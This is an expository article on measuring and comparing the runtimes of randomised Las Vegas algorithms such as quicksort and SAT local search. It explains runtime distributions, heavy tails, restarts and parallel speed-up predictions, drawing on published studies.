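# Comparing the runtimes of randomised algorithms: how reports mislead and how to correct them

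## Las Vegas algorithms and what a runtime comparison measures

A Las Vegas algorithm is a randomised algorithm, one that makes some of its decisions by drawing random numbers. It never returns a wrong answer, but its runtime varies between runs. Many programs for sorting, scheduling, planning and checking logical formulas are Las Vegas algorithms. Since every answer is correct, the choice between two of them depends on how long they take and how often they finish. It is rarely possible to work this out from theory for the algorithms that do best in practice, so people run them and time them. Each measured time is one draw from a distribution of possible times, and two algorithms can rank differently depending on which statistic of that distribution a report uses.

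### Las Vegas and Monte Carlo

Babai (1979) proposed the name "Las Vegas algorithm" in *Monte-Carlo algorithms in graph isomorphism testing* to distinguish these algorithms from Monte Carlo algorithms, which do a fixed amount of work and may return a wrong answer. Babai's example of a Monte Carlo algorithm is the Strassen–Solovay test for prime numbers. A "composite" result is certain, but a "prime" result can't be checked and has a small probability of being wrong. Each round lets a composite number pass at most half the time, so the chance that it passes twenty rounds is at most about one in a million. A Las Vegas algorithm in Babai's sense outputs either the correct answer or a question mark, and the question mark must come up less than half the time. The chance that t independent tries all give question marks is below 2⁻ᵗ.

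A Las Vegas algorithm, unlike a Monte Carlo algorithm, can check its result. Babai's algorithm for finding the symmetries of a graph estimates a series of whole numbers by random sampling. An estimate can be too small but never too large, and the product of the true numbers is known in advance. If the product of the estimates matches that number, every estimate is right. If the product is smaller, the algorithm outputs a question mark instead of an answer.

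Babai's version of a Las Vegas algorithm does a fixed amount of work and may return no answer. Later writers mostly let the algorithm run until it has an answer, so its runtime varies by chance. Babai's version can be converted to the later one by repeating it until an answer appears, which takes fewer than two tries on average. The later version can be converted to Babai's by stopping a long run at some limit and reporting that no answer was found. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 2013), first presented at a 1998 conference, requires that any solution the algorithm returns is valid and that its runtime on each given problem is a random variable. It does not require the algorithm to return anything. *Empirical Analysis of SLS Algorithms*, a draft book chapter, adds that an ordinary deterministic search also fits this definition, with a runtime that happens not to vary,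 though people keep the term for randomised algorithms.

### Quicksort and local search

Randomised quicksort, which Tony Hoare published in 1962, sorts a list by picking one element at random (the splitter), putting every smaller element on its left and every larger one on its right, and then treating the two parts in the same way until no part has more than one element. The list always comes out sorted. The number of comparisons depends on the splitters. With three elements, the middle one comes up first with probability 1/3 and the job takes two comparisons; otherwise it takes three, so the average is 8/3. For n elements the average T(n) obeys

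T(n) = n − 1 + (1/n) · Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ [T(i − 1) + T(n − i)].

The first n − 1 comparisons compare the other elements with the splitter. The sum then averages over the n equally likely positions i of the splitter in the sorted order. In *The Probability Spaces of QuickSort*, Nadareishvili, Oberhauser and Paul (2025) derive this equation from an explicit model of the random choices, a step that textbooks had treated as obvious. They then use the equation to derive the bound T(n) ≤ 2n ln n. For 1,000 elements, the average is at most 13,816 comparisons. The worst case, where every splitter happens to be the smallest or largest element left, takes 499,500.

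The other standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, where the task is to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. The formula is usually a list of clauses, each made of a few conditions joined by "or", and at least one condition in every clause must hold. *A New Method for Solving Hard Satisfiability Problems* (Selman, Levesque and Mitchell, 1992) introduced GSAT, a local search algorithm. GSAT starts from a random assignment. At each step it flips the variable whose change leaves the fewest clauses unsatisfied, breaking ties at random, and it stops when every clause is satisfied. A later version, GWSAT, adds random walk: with a fixed probability, a step instead flips a random variable from a random unsatisfied clause. Both versions check an assignment against every clause before returning it, so a returned answer is always right. Neither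 can show that a formula has no solution, because the search would never stop on such a formula.

An *instance* is one problem, such as one formula, and a *run* is one execution of one algorithm on one instance. The random choices in a run come from a generator that computes its whole sequence from a starting number, the *seed*, so the choices repeat unless the seed changes. The *cutoff* is the limit, in seconds or steps, at which the experimenter stops an unfinished run. The main track of the SAT Competition, a contest between SAT solvers, has a cutoff of 5,000 seconds on each of 300 to 600 instances, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. A *restart* means stopping an unfinished run and starting from scratch with a new seed.

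### Whether a run will ever finish

A run stopped at the cutoff might have finished a second later, or never. Hoos and Stützle sort Las Vegas algorithms into three classes by how P(RT ≤ t), the probability that a run on a given solvable instance finds a solution within time t, behaves as t grows. An algorithm is complete if, for every solvable instance, this probability reaches 1 by some finite time. Quicksort is complete because it needs at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to sort n items. SAT solvers that work systematically through all assignments and use randomness only to choose the order are also complete. An algorithm is approximately complete if, for every solvable instance, the probability approaches 1 as t grows without bound, even if it never reaches 1. It is essentially incomplete if the probability levels off below 1 on at least one solvable instance.

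*On the Run-time Behaviour of Stochastic Local Search Algorithms for SAT* (Hoos, 1999) proves that basic GSAT without restarts is essentially incomplete, using a formula with ten clauses and five variables. The formula is true exactly when two of the variables, x₁ and x₂, are both true. When both are false, one clause is false. Flipping either of them would make two clauses false, so GSAT flips the other three variables forever, which always leaves one clause false. Of the 32 possible starting assignments, 8 are solutions, 16 are one flip from a solution and GSAT makes that flip, and 8 have x₁ and x₂ both false, so GSAT never reaches a solution from them. The probability of success is therefore 25% at the start and 75% after one step, and it stays at 75% however long GSAT runs. If GSAT restarts after every flip, each try succeeds with probability 3/4, and the chance that ten tries in a row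 all fail is about one in a million.

Random walk also lets the search escape the trap, and it makes GWSAT approximately complete on every formula. Hoos's proof compares any assignment that is not a solution with the nearest solution. The assignment leaves some clause unsatisfied, and the solution satisfies that clause, so the two must differ on at least one of its variables. A random walk step can flip that variable and bring the search one flip closer to the solution. If a random walk step happens with probability p, and the formula has k clauses of at most l conditions each, the chance of such a flip is at least p/(k·l). The nearest solution is at most n flips away, where n is the number of variables, so from any position the search reaches a solution within n steps with probability at least p₀ = [p/(k·l)]ⁿ. The probability of finding no solution in t steps is therefore at most (1 − p₀)^⌊t/n⌋,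 which approaches zero as t grows.

The bound is useless for predicting runtime. On the ten-clause formula with p = 1/2, it gives one success in 777,600,000 blocks of five steps, but GWSAT escapes the trap and finds a solution in about five steps on average. Hoos and Stützle call approximate completeness mainly theoretical, whether an algorithm already has it or gains it through restarts, because the times involved are usually far too long to be practical.

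The third class does show up in experiments, though. Hoos ran five local search algorithms on 1,000 solvable graph-colouring problems written as SAT formulas. GWSAT and a relative, WalkSAT, solved every instance in every run, in fewer than 10,000 steps on average. Three newer variants, all of which Hoos had proved essentially incomplete, failed in some runs on 27, 9 and 6 of the instances, even with a cutoff of ten million steps. Where they did not get stuck, the newer variants were generally faster. On a large planning problem, one of them, R-Novelty, found a solution in only 28 of 1,000 runs of a hundred million steps each. When Hoos modified it to take a random walk step 1% of the time, it succeeded in all 1,000 runs, needing about eight million steps per solution.

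### What the user needs the answer for

An algorithm that is usually quick but sometimes gets stuck may be excellent or useless, depending on the application. Hoos and Stützle distinguish three situations. In the first, there is no time limit, as in overnight computation, and they suggest that the mean runtime may be enough for a rough description. In the second, there is a hard limit, as when a robot must act by a certain moment. A late answer is then worthless, so the mean is "basically meaningless" and the right measure is the probability of finishing within the limit. In the third, an answer loses value over time. A function U(t) between 0 and 1 gives the value of an answer at time t, and using it requires the runtime distribution, which gives the probability that a run has finished by each time t.

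*Empirical Analysis of SLS Algorithms* treats this last situation as the general one and the other two as special cases. With no time limit, U is constant. With a hard limit, U is 1 up to the deadline and 0 afterwards. Intermediate cases include renting expensive hardware, where the answer keeps its value but each further second costs money, so U falls by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage per unit of time. The chapter proposes U(t) · P(RT ≤ t) as a measure and recommends the cutoff t that maximises it.

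The case with no limit fits less neatly. If U were constant, an answer after a year would be worth as much as an answer after a minute, and nobody would have a reason to prefer the lower mean. People who compare means typically have many problems to solve one after another and care about the total time. The mean is the right measure for them because every extra second counts equally against an algorithm, which a constant U leaves out.

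Which of two algorithms is better can depend on how long they have to run. *Evaluating Randomized Algorithms*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, reports a small experiment that ran several local search algorithms 1,000 times each on one scheduling problem, stopping every run after 1,000 steps. One greedy algorithm solved the problem within 10 steps in about half of its runs, but within 1,000 steps in only about 80% of them. A greedy algorithm with random walk solved it within 10 steps in about 12% of its runs and within 1,000 steps in all of them.

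### Two sources of randomness

All of these probabilities concern one fixed instance, and only the algorithm's own choices vary. The choice of instances is a second source of variation and needs to be kept separate. For example, a deterministic quicksort that always takes the first element as its splitter also needs at most 2n ln n comparisons on average over all orderings of the input, if each ordering is equally likely. But on a sorted list of 1,000 elements, it always makes 499,500 comparisons. The randomised version has the same average on that list as on any other. Stanford's lecture notes *Randomized Algorithms and Quicksort* (2023) stress that the randomised version's guarantee holds for the worst input and averages only over the random choices.

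SAT researchers often test on randomly generated formulas. Hoos and Stützle object that averaging over such a set mixes variation from the algorithm's random choices with variation between formulas. Running the algorithm on one formula with ten different seeds measures the first kind of variation. Running it once on each of ten formulas measures both together, and because each formula then has only one runtime, later analysis cannot show whether a slow run was due to a hard formula or a bad seed.

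### Two solvers, ten runs each

In an invented example, two SAT solvers, A and B, each run ten times on the same instance, with a different seed each time and a cutoff of 100 seconds per run. Because the instance is fixed, all the variation in each solver's runtimes comes from its random choices.

| Solver | Runtimes of the finished runs, in seconds | Finished | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 7 of 10 | 5.5 |
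| B | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 60, 75, 95 | 10 of 10 | 42.5 |

The median of ten runs is halfway between the fifth and sixth shortest, which are 5 and 6 seconds for A and 40 and 45 seconds for B. Three of A's runs had not finished after 100 seconds and might never have, so they rank behind the other seven. By the median, A is almost eight times as fast as B, but B finished all ten runs and A only seven.

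## The runtime distribution

The *runtime distribution* of an algorithm on one instance is the function F(t) = P(RT ≤ t), the probability that a run finishes within time t. The share of runs that have finished by t estimates F(t). Plotting this share against t for both solvers shows that solver A has the shorter median and that solver B finished more runs. The mean, the median and the chance of meeting any deadline all follow from F, but very different distributions can have the same mean or the same median.

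A's curve leaves zero at 2 seconds, reaches 0.7 at 8 and then stays flat until the cutoff at 100. B's curve stays at zero until 20 seconds and then climbs in fairly even steps. It draws level with A at 50 seconds, overtakes it at 60 and reaches 1 at 95. A is the better choice for a user who needs an answer within 50 seconds, and B is the better choice for a user who can wait a minute or more.

The horizontal axis can show operations instead of seconds. For local search, the natural unit is one step, such as one flip of a variable, and Hoos and Stützle call the result a run-length distribution. In one example in *Empirical Analysis of SLS Algorithms*, a WalkSAT step took 0.027 milliseconds on one formula and 0.035 on two others, only because the first formula ran on a faster machine. Counting steps removes that difference and works as long as all steps require about the same amount of computation.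 An algorithm that mixes short and long steps needs a separate count and a weight for each kind.

### Measuring a curve

The procedure that Hoos and Stützle proposed in 1998 starts with running the algorithm n times on a single instance, without restarts and with a very high cutoff, and recording how many steps each successful run needed. The height of the estimated curve at i steps is the fraction of all n runs that succeeded within i steps. Because n includes the unfinished runs, the curve stays below 1 if there are any.

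Choosing a high enough cutoff is partly guesswork. *Empirical Analysis of SLS Algorithms* gives a rule of thumb for experiments with 100 to 10,000 runs: if a cutoff 10 to 100 times as high does not raise the share of successful runs, that share is a reasonable estimate of the level where the curve flattens out.

The experimenter then looks at the curve and guesses which family of distributions it belongs to. A common candidate is the exponential distribution,

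F(x) = 1 − 2^(−x/m),

where m is the median. After choosing the m that fits best, the experimenter applies a goodness-of-fit test. The χ² test, for example, sorts the runs into intervals and compares the number in each with the number that the fitted curve predicts. If the curve passes, the guess becomes a hypothesis about a whole class of instances, which the experimenter can test on many other instances, one at a time.

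In a worked example from the same chapter, WalkSAT solved a hard formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses in each of 1,000 runs. The quickest run took 107 steps and the slowest 443,496. The best-fitting exponential curve had a median of 39,225 steps, against a measured median of 38,911, and it passed the χ² test. An exponential distribution with that median has a mean and standard deviation of about 56,600. The measured mean was 57,606 and the measured standard deviation was 58,954.

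### What the mean and standard deviation leave open

Hoos and Stützle show why it helps to know the runtime distribution, using an algorithm whose runtime has a mean and standard deviation of 100 seconds, which they call typical of local search on SAT. In their example, a user wants to know how long to wait for a 99% chance of an answer.

If an algorithm's mean runtime is 100 seconds, a user may want to know how long to allow so that a run has at most a 0.01 chance of taking longer. With the mean alone, the user has to rely on Markov's inequality, P(RT > t) ≤ E(RT)/t, which holds for any runtime and gives 10,000 seconds. If the user also knows that the standard deviation σ is 100 seconds, Chebyshev's inequality, P(|RT − E(RT)| ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/ε², gives a bound of 0.01 at ε = 1,000, so 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 seconds is enough. If the user also knows that the runtime is exponential, the chance that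 a run is still going after t seconds is e^(−t/100), which falls to 0.01 at t = 100 · ln 100, or about 460 seconds.

The first two figures are safe upper limits for every algorithm with that mean and standard deviation. The third is right only if the runtime is exponential, which the mean and standard deviation can't establish. An algorithm that finishes at once in half of its runs and after 200 seconds in the other half has the same mean and standard deviation, but needs 200 seconds for a 99% chance of finishing. Another algorithm, which takes about 86 seconds in 98% of its runs and 800 seconds in the rest, also has the same mean and standard deviation, but needs 800 seconds. On a measured curve, the answer is the time at which the curve reaches 0.99. This requires no assumption about the curve's family, but with 100 runs that time depends on the slowest one or two.

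### Exponential and Weibull curves

Hoos and Stützle tried their method on GWSAT, the random-walk version of GSAT. They ran GWSAT 200 times at each of several walk probabilities on a hard random 3-SAT formula, in which every clause has three conditions and there are about 4.3 times as many clauses as variables. Random 3-SAT formulas with this ratio are the hardest on average, and about half of them have a solution.

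At the best walk probability, the exponential curve passed the test. It also passed at higher ones, where every success probability took longer to reach by the same constant factor. Below the best setting, the exponential no longer fitted, but a Weibull distribution did:

F(x) = 1 − 2^(−(x/m)^α), with α < 1.

With α = 1 this is the exponential again. A smaller α lengthens the tail. If α is 0.5, for example, half of the runs still finish within m steps, but a 99% chance of finishing takes about 44m steps, compared with 6.6m for the exponential. Too little random walk therefore slows the search by a larger factor the more certain the user wants to be of finishing, while too much slows it by the same factor at every level of certainty. In *An Empirical Study of Optimal Noise and Runtime Distributions in Local Search*, Kroc, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) later found that the tail at low noise settings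 is even slower, and is in fact heavy.

Hoos and Stützle (1999), in *Towards a Characterisation of the Behaviour of Stochastic Local Search Algorithms*, extended the exponential result to WalkSAT on hard random 3-SAT formulas and to planning and graph-colouring problems written as SAT. Hoos (2002), in *A Mixture-Model for the Behaviour of SLS Algorithms for SAT*, reported exceptions even among hard random formulas at near-best settings. On a small but significant number of these formulas, the curve is a mixture of two exponentials, one fast and one slow.

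Hoos suspected that the slow part came from traps, regions that attract the search but contain no solution, and tested this by building formulas with a trap. Each was made by joining two easy formulas that had one solution each, using a variable that switches between them, and adding a clause that rules out one of the two solutions. On one such formula, GWSAT's runtimes in 49% of runs roughly followed an exponential distribution with a median of 3,700 steps. In the other 51%, the median was five million steps. The experiment shows that traps can produce such curves, but it does not prove that they cause all the irregular curves on random formulas.

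### Memory and restarts

An exponential runtime has no memory. The probability that a run lasts longer than s is 2^(−s/m). Among the runs still going at time s, the share that go on for more than another t is therefore

2^(−(s+t)/m) / 2^(−s/m) = 2^(−t/m),

which is the same as for a run that has just started. An hour of unsuccessful search brings such an algorithm no closer to the end. Restarting it neither helps nor hurts, and one run of 1,000 steps succeeds exactly as often as ten runs of 100 steps.

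For any other curve, the two options differ. One run of length t fails with probability 1 − F(t), while p runs of length t/p all fail with probability (1 − F(t/p))^p. If the curve becomes steeper than an exponential, a run that has already lasted a while is more likely to finish soon than a new one, so restarting wastes its progress. Solver B is like this. None of its runs finished in under 20 seconds, so restarting every 15 seconds might keep it from ever finishing. If the curve becomes flatter than an exponential, as A's does after 8 seconds, a new run is more likely to finish soon than an old one, so restarting helps.

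According to the fitted curve from Hoos's formula with the trap, a single GWSAT run of 100,000 steps has about a 50% chance of success. A run of 10,000 steps has about a 41% chance, so the chance that at least one of ten such runs succeeds is over 99%.

### Dominance and crossing curves

One algorithm *dominates* another on an instance if its probability of having finished by time t is at least as high for every t, and higher for some t. Hoos and Stützle add that both algorithms should run at their best parameter settings. The mean runtime is the area between the curve and the horizontal line at 1, so the dominant algorithm has the lower mean. It is also at least as likely to meet any deadline, and at least as good for any user who values an early answer at least as much as a late one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because their curves cross.

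The curves of real algorithms can cross too. *Empirical Analysis of SLS Algorithms* compares two algorithms that search for the shortest round trip through 318 cities. An iterated local search sometimes succeeds after 0.2 seconds. An ant colony algorithm, which maintains many candidate tours at once, has practically no chance of succeeding in the first 10 seconds, but from somewhere between 20 and 30 seconds onwards it is more likely to have succeeded than the local search.

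When two algorithms' curves cross, the cutoff determines which algorithm looks better. Hoos and Stützle show two algorithms whose curves on the same instance cross at about 120 steps. The first algorithm is ahead before that point, but only about 9% of its runs ever succeed. The second keeps improving and is approximately complete. An experiment with a cutoff of 100 steps would favour the first algorithm, and one with a cutoff of 1,000 steps would favour the second.

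The first algorithm is nevertheless better if it restarts. To find its best cutoff, Hoos and Stützle look for the exponential curve with the smallest median that still touches the measured curve. The two curves touch at the best cutoff, here about 57 steps, and the exponential has a median of 744 steps. About one try in nineteen succeeds within 57 steps, so thirteen tries give an even chance of success. With these restarts, the first algorithm is about 24% faster than the second and dominates it.

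This gain assumes that restarting takes no time. In the WalkSAT timings above, setting up a new search took as long as about 30 steps. If the same were true here, each try of 57 steps would take about 50% longer, which would more than cancel the 24% gain. Hoos and Stützle also chose the cutoff after seeing the curve for this instance, and the best cutoff can vary considerably between instances.

Even with restarts, the better algorithm can still depend on the time limit. For another pair of algorithms from the same paper, the curves cross near 420 steps and the early leader levels off near 8%. Restarting the early leader every 170 steps keeps it ahead only up to about 500 steps, after which the other algorithm is strictly better. A user who knows the time limit can choose between them. Switching from one to the other after 500 steps would not combine their advantages, because the second search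 would start from zero with 500 steps already used.

A crossing or a plateau can also point to an improvement. In *On the Empirical Evaluation of Las Vegas Algorithms*, Hoos and Stützle advise checking every comparison for crossings, since these often mean that a combination of the algorithms would work better than either alone. They added random walk steps to R-Novelty after its curves had flattened early on several instances, such as a hard graph-colouring problem written as SAT.

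### Independent parallel runs

The simplest way to use n processors is to start n copies of the algorithm with different seeds and stop them all when the first one finishes. The probability that at least one has finished by time t is 1 − (1 − F(t))ⁿ. If the runtime is exponential, the time until the first copy finishes is also exponential, with median m/n instead of m, so the speed-up is exactly n. If the curve is flatter than an exponential, the speed-up is more than n, but only compared with a single run that never restarts.

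The speed-up stops growing if every run needs some minimum time. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, derived the formula for an exponential runtime that starts at a minimum x₀ and takes 1/λ longer on average. The speed-up on n processors is

(x₀ + 1/λ) / (x₀ + 1/(nλ)),

which approaches 1 + 1/(x₀λ) as n grows. With a minimum of 100 seconds and an average of 1,000 seconds on top, ten processors give a speed-up of 5.5, a hundred give 10, and no number of processors gives more than 11.

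To test such predictions, they ran one local search program about 650 times on each of three puzzles, fitted a distribution to each set of runs and compared the predicted speed-up with the average of 50 parallel runs. On 256 cores, counted in search steps, the results were:

| Puzzle | Fitted distribution | Predicted speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costas arrays (grid patterns from radar) | exponential | 256 | 290.5 |
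| All-interval series (sequences of notes) | exponential with a minimum | 67.2 | 48.0 |
| Magic squares | lognormal with a minimum | 39.7 | 45.0 |

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the runtime follows a bell curve. Parallel search did better on the Costas problem than the theory predicted, but the mean of 50 exponential runtimes has a standard error of about 14%, which is enough to explain the difference. The prediction for the all-interval series was clearly too optimistic. One weakness of the method is that it sets x₀ to the shortest run in the sample. Truchet and colleagues note that the true minimum is zero, because a random starting point can be a solution.

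How quickly parallel runs succeed depends on the early part of the single-run curve. Running n independent copies reaches success probability p at the time a single run reaches 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n). For a 95% chance of success, ten processors need to run only until the single-run curve reaches 26%, and 384 processors only until it reaches 0.8%.

The ranking of two solvers by mean runtime can reverse when they run on more cores. Arbelaez, Truchet and Codognet (2013), in *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction*, compared two SAT solvers, Sparrow and CCASAT, on ten random formulas, with 500 runs of each solver per formula on one core and 50 on 384 cores. CCASAT had the lower mean on all ten formulas on one core, but Sparrow had the lower mean on nine of them on 384 cores. On one formula, CCASAT averaged 477 seconds and Sparrow 1,028 on one core, while on 384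 cores CCASAT averaged 16.3 seconds and Sparrow 9.0.

If CCASAT had dominated Sparrow on one core, it would also have dominated it on 384, because 1 − (1 − F(t))ⁿ rises whenever F(t) does. If that formula holds, the single-core curves must therefore cross among the very fastest runs. The shortest of Sparrow's 500 runs took 6.8 seconds and the shortest of CCASAT's took 18.1, a difference that the single-core means did not show.

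### Where the method is costly or fails

Hoos and Stützle argue that measuring a runtime distribution takes hardly more computing than getting a stable estimate of the mean, since the same runs supply both. This is true, but an experimenter who wants to cover many instances may settle for one run on each. With 300 instances and a cutoff of 5,000 seconds, as in a small SAT Competition, one run per instance takes at most about 17 days of computing, while a thousand runs per instance could take 47 years.

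The estimated curve is imprecise when there are few runs. Where the true height is 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is 0.16 with ten runs and 0.016 with a thousand. Solver A's plateau at 0.7 comes from ten runs, so the true level could easily be 0.5 or 0.85.

Curves also do not give a single ranking. Comparing them divides a set of instances into those where the first algorithm dominates, those where the second does, and those where the curves cross. Chiarandini, Paquete and colleagues, in *Experiments on Metaheuristics*, recommend checking for dominance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two curves. When neither curve dominates, they write, it is "not trivial to decide which distribution we may prefer". They also warn that the standard tests are unsuitable when the cutoff stopped some runs.

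The fitted distributions are the least reliable part. When Hoos and Stützle fitted exponential distributions to WalkSAT's runtimes on 1,000 random formulas, the test rejected the fit for most formulas, though almost all of the hardest ones passed. The fits were poor in the lower part of the curve because a search needs some steps to get near a solution, and this start-up phase takes up a larger share of a short run.

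The distribution that fits also depends on the solver. For the six of ten random formulas that came from the hardest region, Arbelaez and colleagues could rule out an exponential with a minimum for both solvers, while a lognormal passed for eleven of the twelve formula–solver pairs. Sparrow's runtimes fitted a plain exponential on six of nine hand-built instances, and its speed-up on 384 cores was between about 280 and 375. CCASAT's runtimes on one of these instances fitted none of the four families tested. Passing a test is only weak evidence that a distribution is right. A test on 200 runs, as in the GWSAT experiment, misses deviations that a test on 1,000 would catch, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that Arbelaez and colleagues used is too lenient when the parameters are estimated from the same runs.

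A poor fit at the shortest runtimes has little effect on an estimate of the median, but it matters in estimates for short deadlines or many processors, which depend on that part of the curve. In these cases, it is safer to read the probabilities off the measured curve, which requires no formula, only enough runs to include some fast ones.

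## When the mean runtime misleads: heavy tails and restarts

Most reports reduce the runtime distribution to its mean. Longer runs contribute more to the mean, so it can depend almost entirely on very long runs, which an experiment is least likely to include.

Suppose a solver takes 1 second in 999 runs out of 1,000 and a million seconds in the other one. Its mean runtime is about 1,001 seconds, of which the rare long run contributes 1,000. An experimenter who runs the solver 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no long run, and will then report a mean of 1 second. One long run among the 100 would raise the reported mean to about 10,000 seconds. Both figures are far from the true mean, and the experimenter could not tell this from either sample.

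A bigger sample solves the problem for this solver. Among 100,000 runs, about 100 would be long, and the sample mean would usually be within about 10% of the true mean. The case against the mean is stronger if longer runs are always possible, each rare but long enough to outweigh all the runs before it. The sample mean then jumps whenever such a run occurs and never settles.

### The definition of a heavy tail

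A runtime T has a *heavy tail* if, for large t,

P(T > t) ≈ C · t^(−α),

where C is a positive constant and α is between 0 and 2. The smaller α is, the more slowly the chance of a long run falls. If α is 0.5, a run is only ten times less likely to last longer than 100t than to last longer than t. For an exponential runtime with a mean of t, the same chance would fall by a factor of about 10⁴³.

The mean is the area above the runtime curve, which is the integral of P(T > t) over all t. The integral of t^(−α) from 1 to b is (b^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) for α < 1 and ln b for α = 1. Both grow without limit as b grows, so the mean is infinite if α is 1 or less. The variance depends on the integral of 2t · P(T > t), which is finite only if α is greater than 2, so every heavy-tailed runtime has an infinite variance.

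The same formula shows why the sample mean can fail to settle as more runs are added. The longest of n runs typically lasts about t = (Cn)^(1/α), the time at which n · P(T > t) = 1. With α = 0.5, this time grows with the square of n. The longest run adds its length divided by n to the sample mean, and this contribution grows in proportion to n, so an experiment with ten times as many runs tends to give a mean ten times as high.

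In a simple random walk, a walker on a line moves one step left or right with equal probability, and T is the number of steps until the walker first returns to the start. The walker is certain to return, but T has a heavy tail with α = 0.5, so its expected value is infinite. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, simulated 10,000 such walks. Half of the walkers returned within two steps, but 1% took more than 5,000 steps and several took almost a million.

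### Experiments on backtracking search

Backtracking search builds a solution one choice at a time and undoes its latest choices when it reaches a contradiction. It is complete and usually deterministic. Gomes and colleagues randomised several backtracking solvers by making them choose the next variable at random from those that the solver's selection rule rated as tied for best or within a set percentage of the best. They then ran a solver up to 10,000 times on a single instance with different seeds, and usually capped each run at a million backtracks.

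One instance was a Latin square, an 11 × 11 grid in which each of 11 symbols must appear once in every row and every column, with 30% of the cells already filled in. Half of the runs finished with at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000, so the mean is at least 500. As the number of runs grew, the sample median quickly settled at 1, while the sample mean kept jumping. On a school timetable written as a SAT formula, 80% of the runs found a solution within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had found none after a million, so the mean is at least 50,000.

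If the tail is heavy, P(T > t) is a straight line with slope −α on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the measured tails were close to straight. Gomes and colleagues estimated α from roughly the longest 30% of the runs on each instance, correcting for runs that had reached the limit. The estimates were 0.47 for the Latin square, 0.22 for the timetable and 0.10 for assigning a program's values to processor registers. For a logistics planning problem, α was 0.36 with the solver Satz and 0.67 with Relsat, which analyses each contradiction to avoid repeating it. An earlier paper, Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998), *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, had reported 0.7 for scheduling a 12-team sports season. All these values are below 1 and so imply an infinite mean.

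The power law must end somewhere, because a complete search has only finitely many assignments to try. Gomes and colleagues accept this point, which they credit to Hoos, and describe the tails as truncated. They reply that the upper limit grows exponentially with the size of the problem and that searches don't generally reach it in practice. The true mean is therefore finite, but it depends on runs far longer than any the experimenters completed, and the sample mean is as unstable as it would be if the true mean were infinite.

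### Where heavy tails appear

A very long run starts with a bad early choice. If no solution is compatible with that choice, the solver has to explore everything below it, a dead-end subtree, before it can undo the choice. Heavy tails arise if deep dead ends are rare but not rare enough. Suppose the chance of hitting a dead end deeper than N levels falls like e^(−bN), while the work needed to explore one grows like kᴺ. A dead end then takes more than t backtracks if N > ln t / ln k, and the chance of this is proportional to

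e^(−b · ln t / ln k) = t^(−b / ln k).

This is a power law with α = b / ln k.

In *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions* (2005), Gomes, Fernández and colleagues tested this model on random constraint problems, in which each variable takes one of several values and some pairs of values are forbidden. They ran the solver at least 10,000 times on each instance without a cutoff, which left no unfinished runs to account for but restricted them to small problems. On one instance with 20 variables, they measured b = 0.408 and k = 4.832, so the model gives α = 0.26, while the runtimes gave 0.27. On an instance of another type, the model gave 0.439 and the runtimes gave 0.443.

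In the same experiments, with 17 variables of 8 values each, the tails were heavy when fewer than about 9% of the value pairs were forbidden. As more pairs were forbidden, the tails began to fall exponentially, and at 24% nearly all runs were long. Heavy tails therefore occur on the easier instances, where most runs are short. Some runs on these instances were longer than the longest runs on the hard ones, because a dead end in a loosely constrained problem leaves more combinations to try. With stronger solvers, heavy tails extended further towards the hardest instances.

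In *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?*, Jia and Moore study two backtracking algorithms that colour the points of a random graph with three colours so that linked points always differ. They prove that on graphs where each point has on average between 1 and about 3.8 links, either algorithm has a positive probability of finishing without backtracking, yet the expected number of backtracks grows exponentially with the number of points. This happens because the algorithm can leave three mutually linked points with only red and green available. No later choice can repair this, so the algorithm recolours the rest of the graph over and over until it backtracks far enough. The probabilities cover the choice of graph as well as the algorithm's own choices, and Jia and Moore support the power law itself only with experiments and informal arguments.

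Many runtimes have no heavy tail. Gomes and colleagues found none on unsolvable instances, where a solver must rule out every possibility and can't finish early by luck. They also found none when they ran WalkSAT, a local search algorithm, on the logistics problem that gave the backtracking solvers heavy tails, which agrees with Hoos's exponential curves. Even backtracking search had no heavy tail on a blocks-world problem, a planning task about stacking blocks.

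The *long tail* lies between the heavy tail and the exponential. A runtime is long-tailed if, for every fixed s, the share of runs still going at time t that last beyond t + s approaches 1 as t grows. Lognormal runtimes are long-tailed although their mean and variance are finite, and so are Weibull runtimes whose tails decay more slowly than an exponential. In *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms*, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) found such tails in three local search solvers by running them on modified formulas. They made 5,000 versions of each formula by adding random clauses that follow logically from the original, and averaged 100 runs on each version. For the simplest solver, a lognormal curve fitted these averages on 225 of 230 formulas. The variation they measured is between versions of a formula, and it adds to the variation between seeds.

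Modern backtracking solvers, which learn a new clause from each contradiction, also have long-tailed runtimes. Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (*Too much information*, 2022) gave one of them, Glucose 4.1, random selections of clauses it had learned on an earlier run. The extra clauses usually helped, but sometimes slowed the solver drastically. The runtimes followed mixtures of Weibull distributions, and on 32% of the instances the distribution of at least one measure of effort had more than one peak. They point out that a long tail is not the same as a heavy one, so these results do not show infinite means.

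### The expected time with restarts

A restart limits how much time a bad early choice can cost. Let the solver run for at most c seconds and start again with a new seed if it has not finished. One try takes min(T, c) seconds, and it succeeds with probability F(c). If it fails, the solver is back where it began. The expected total time E therefore satisfies

E = E[min(T, c)] + (1 − F(c)) · E,

which gives

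E = E[min(T, c)] / F(c).

With a restart every c seconds, the expected time E[min(T, c)]/F(c) is finite whenever F(c) > 0, even if T has an infinite mean, because min(T, c) never exceeds c. The chance of still having no answer after s seconds is at most (1 − F(c))^⌊s/c⌋, which falls exponentially. Restarts therefore remove the heavy tail, as Gomes and colleagues proved in 1998. If each try also takes r seconds to set up, the expected time rises by r/F(c).

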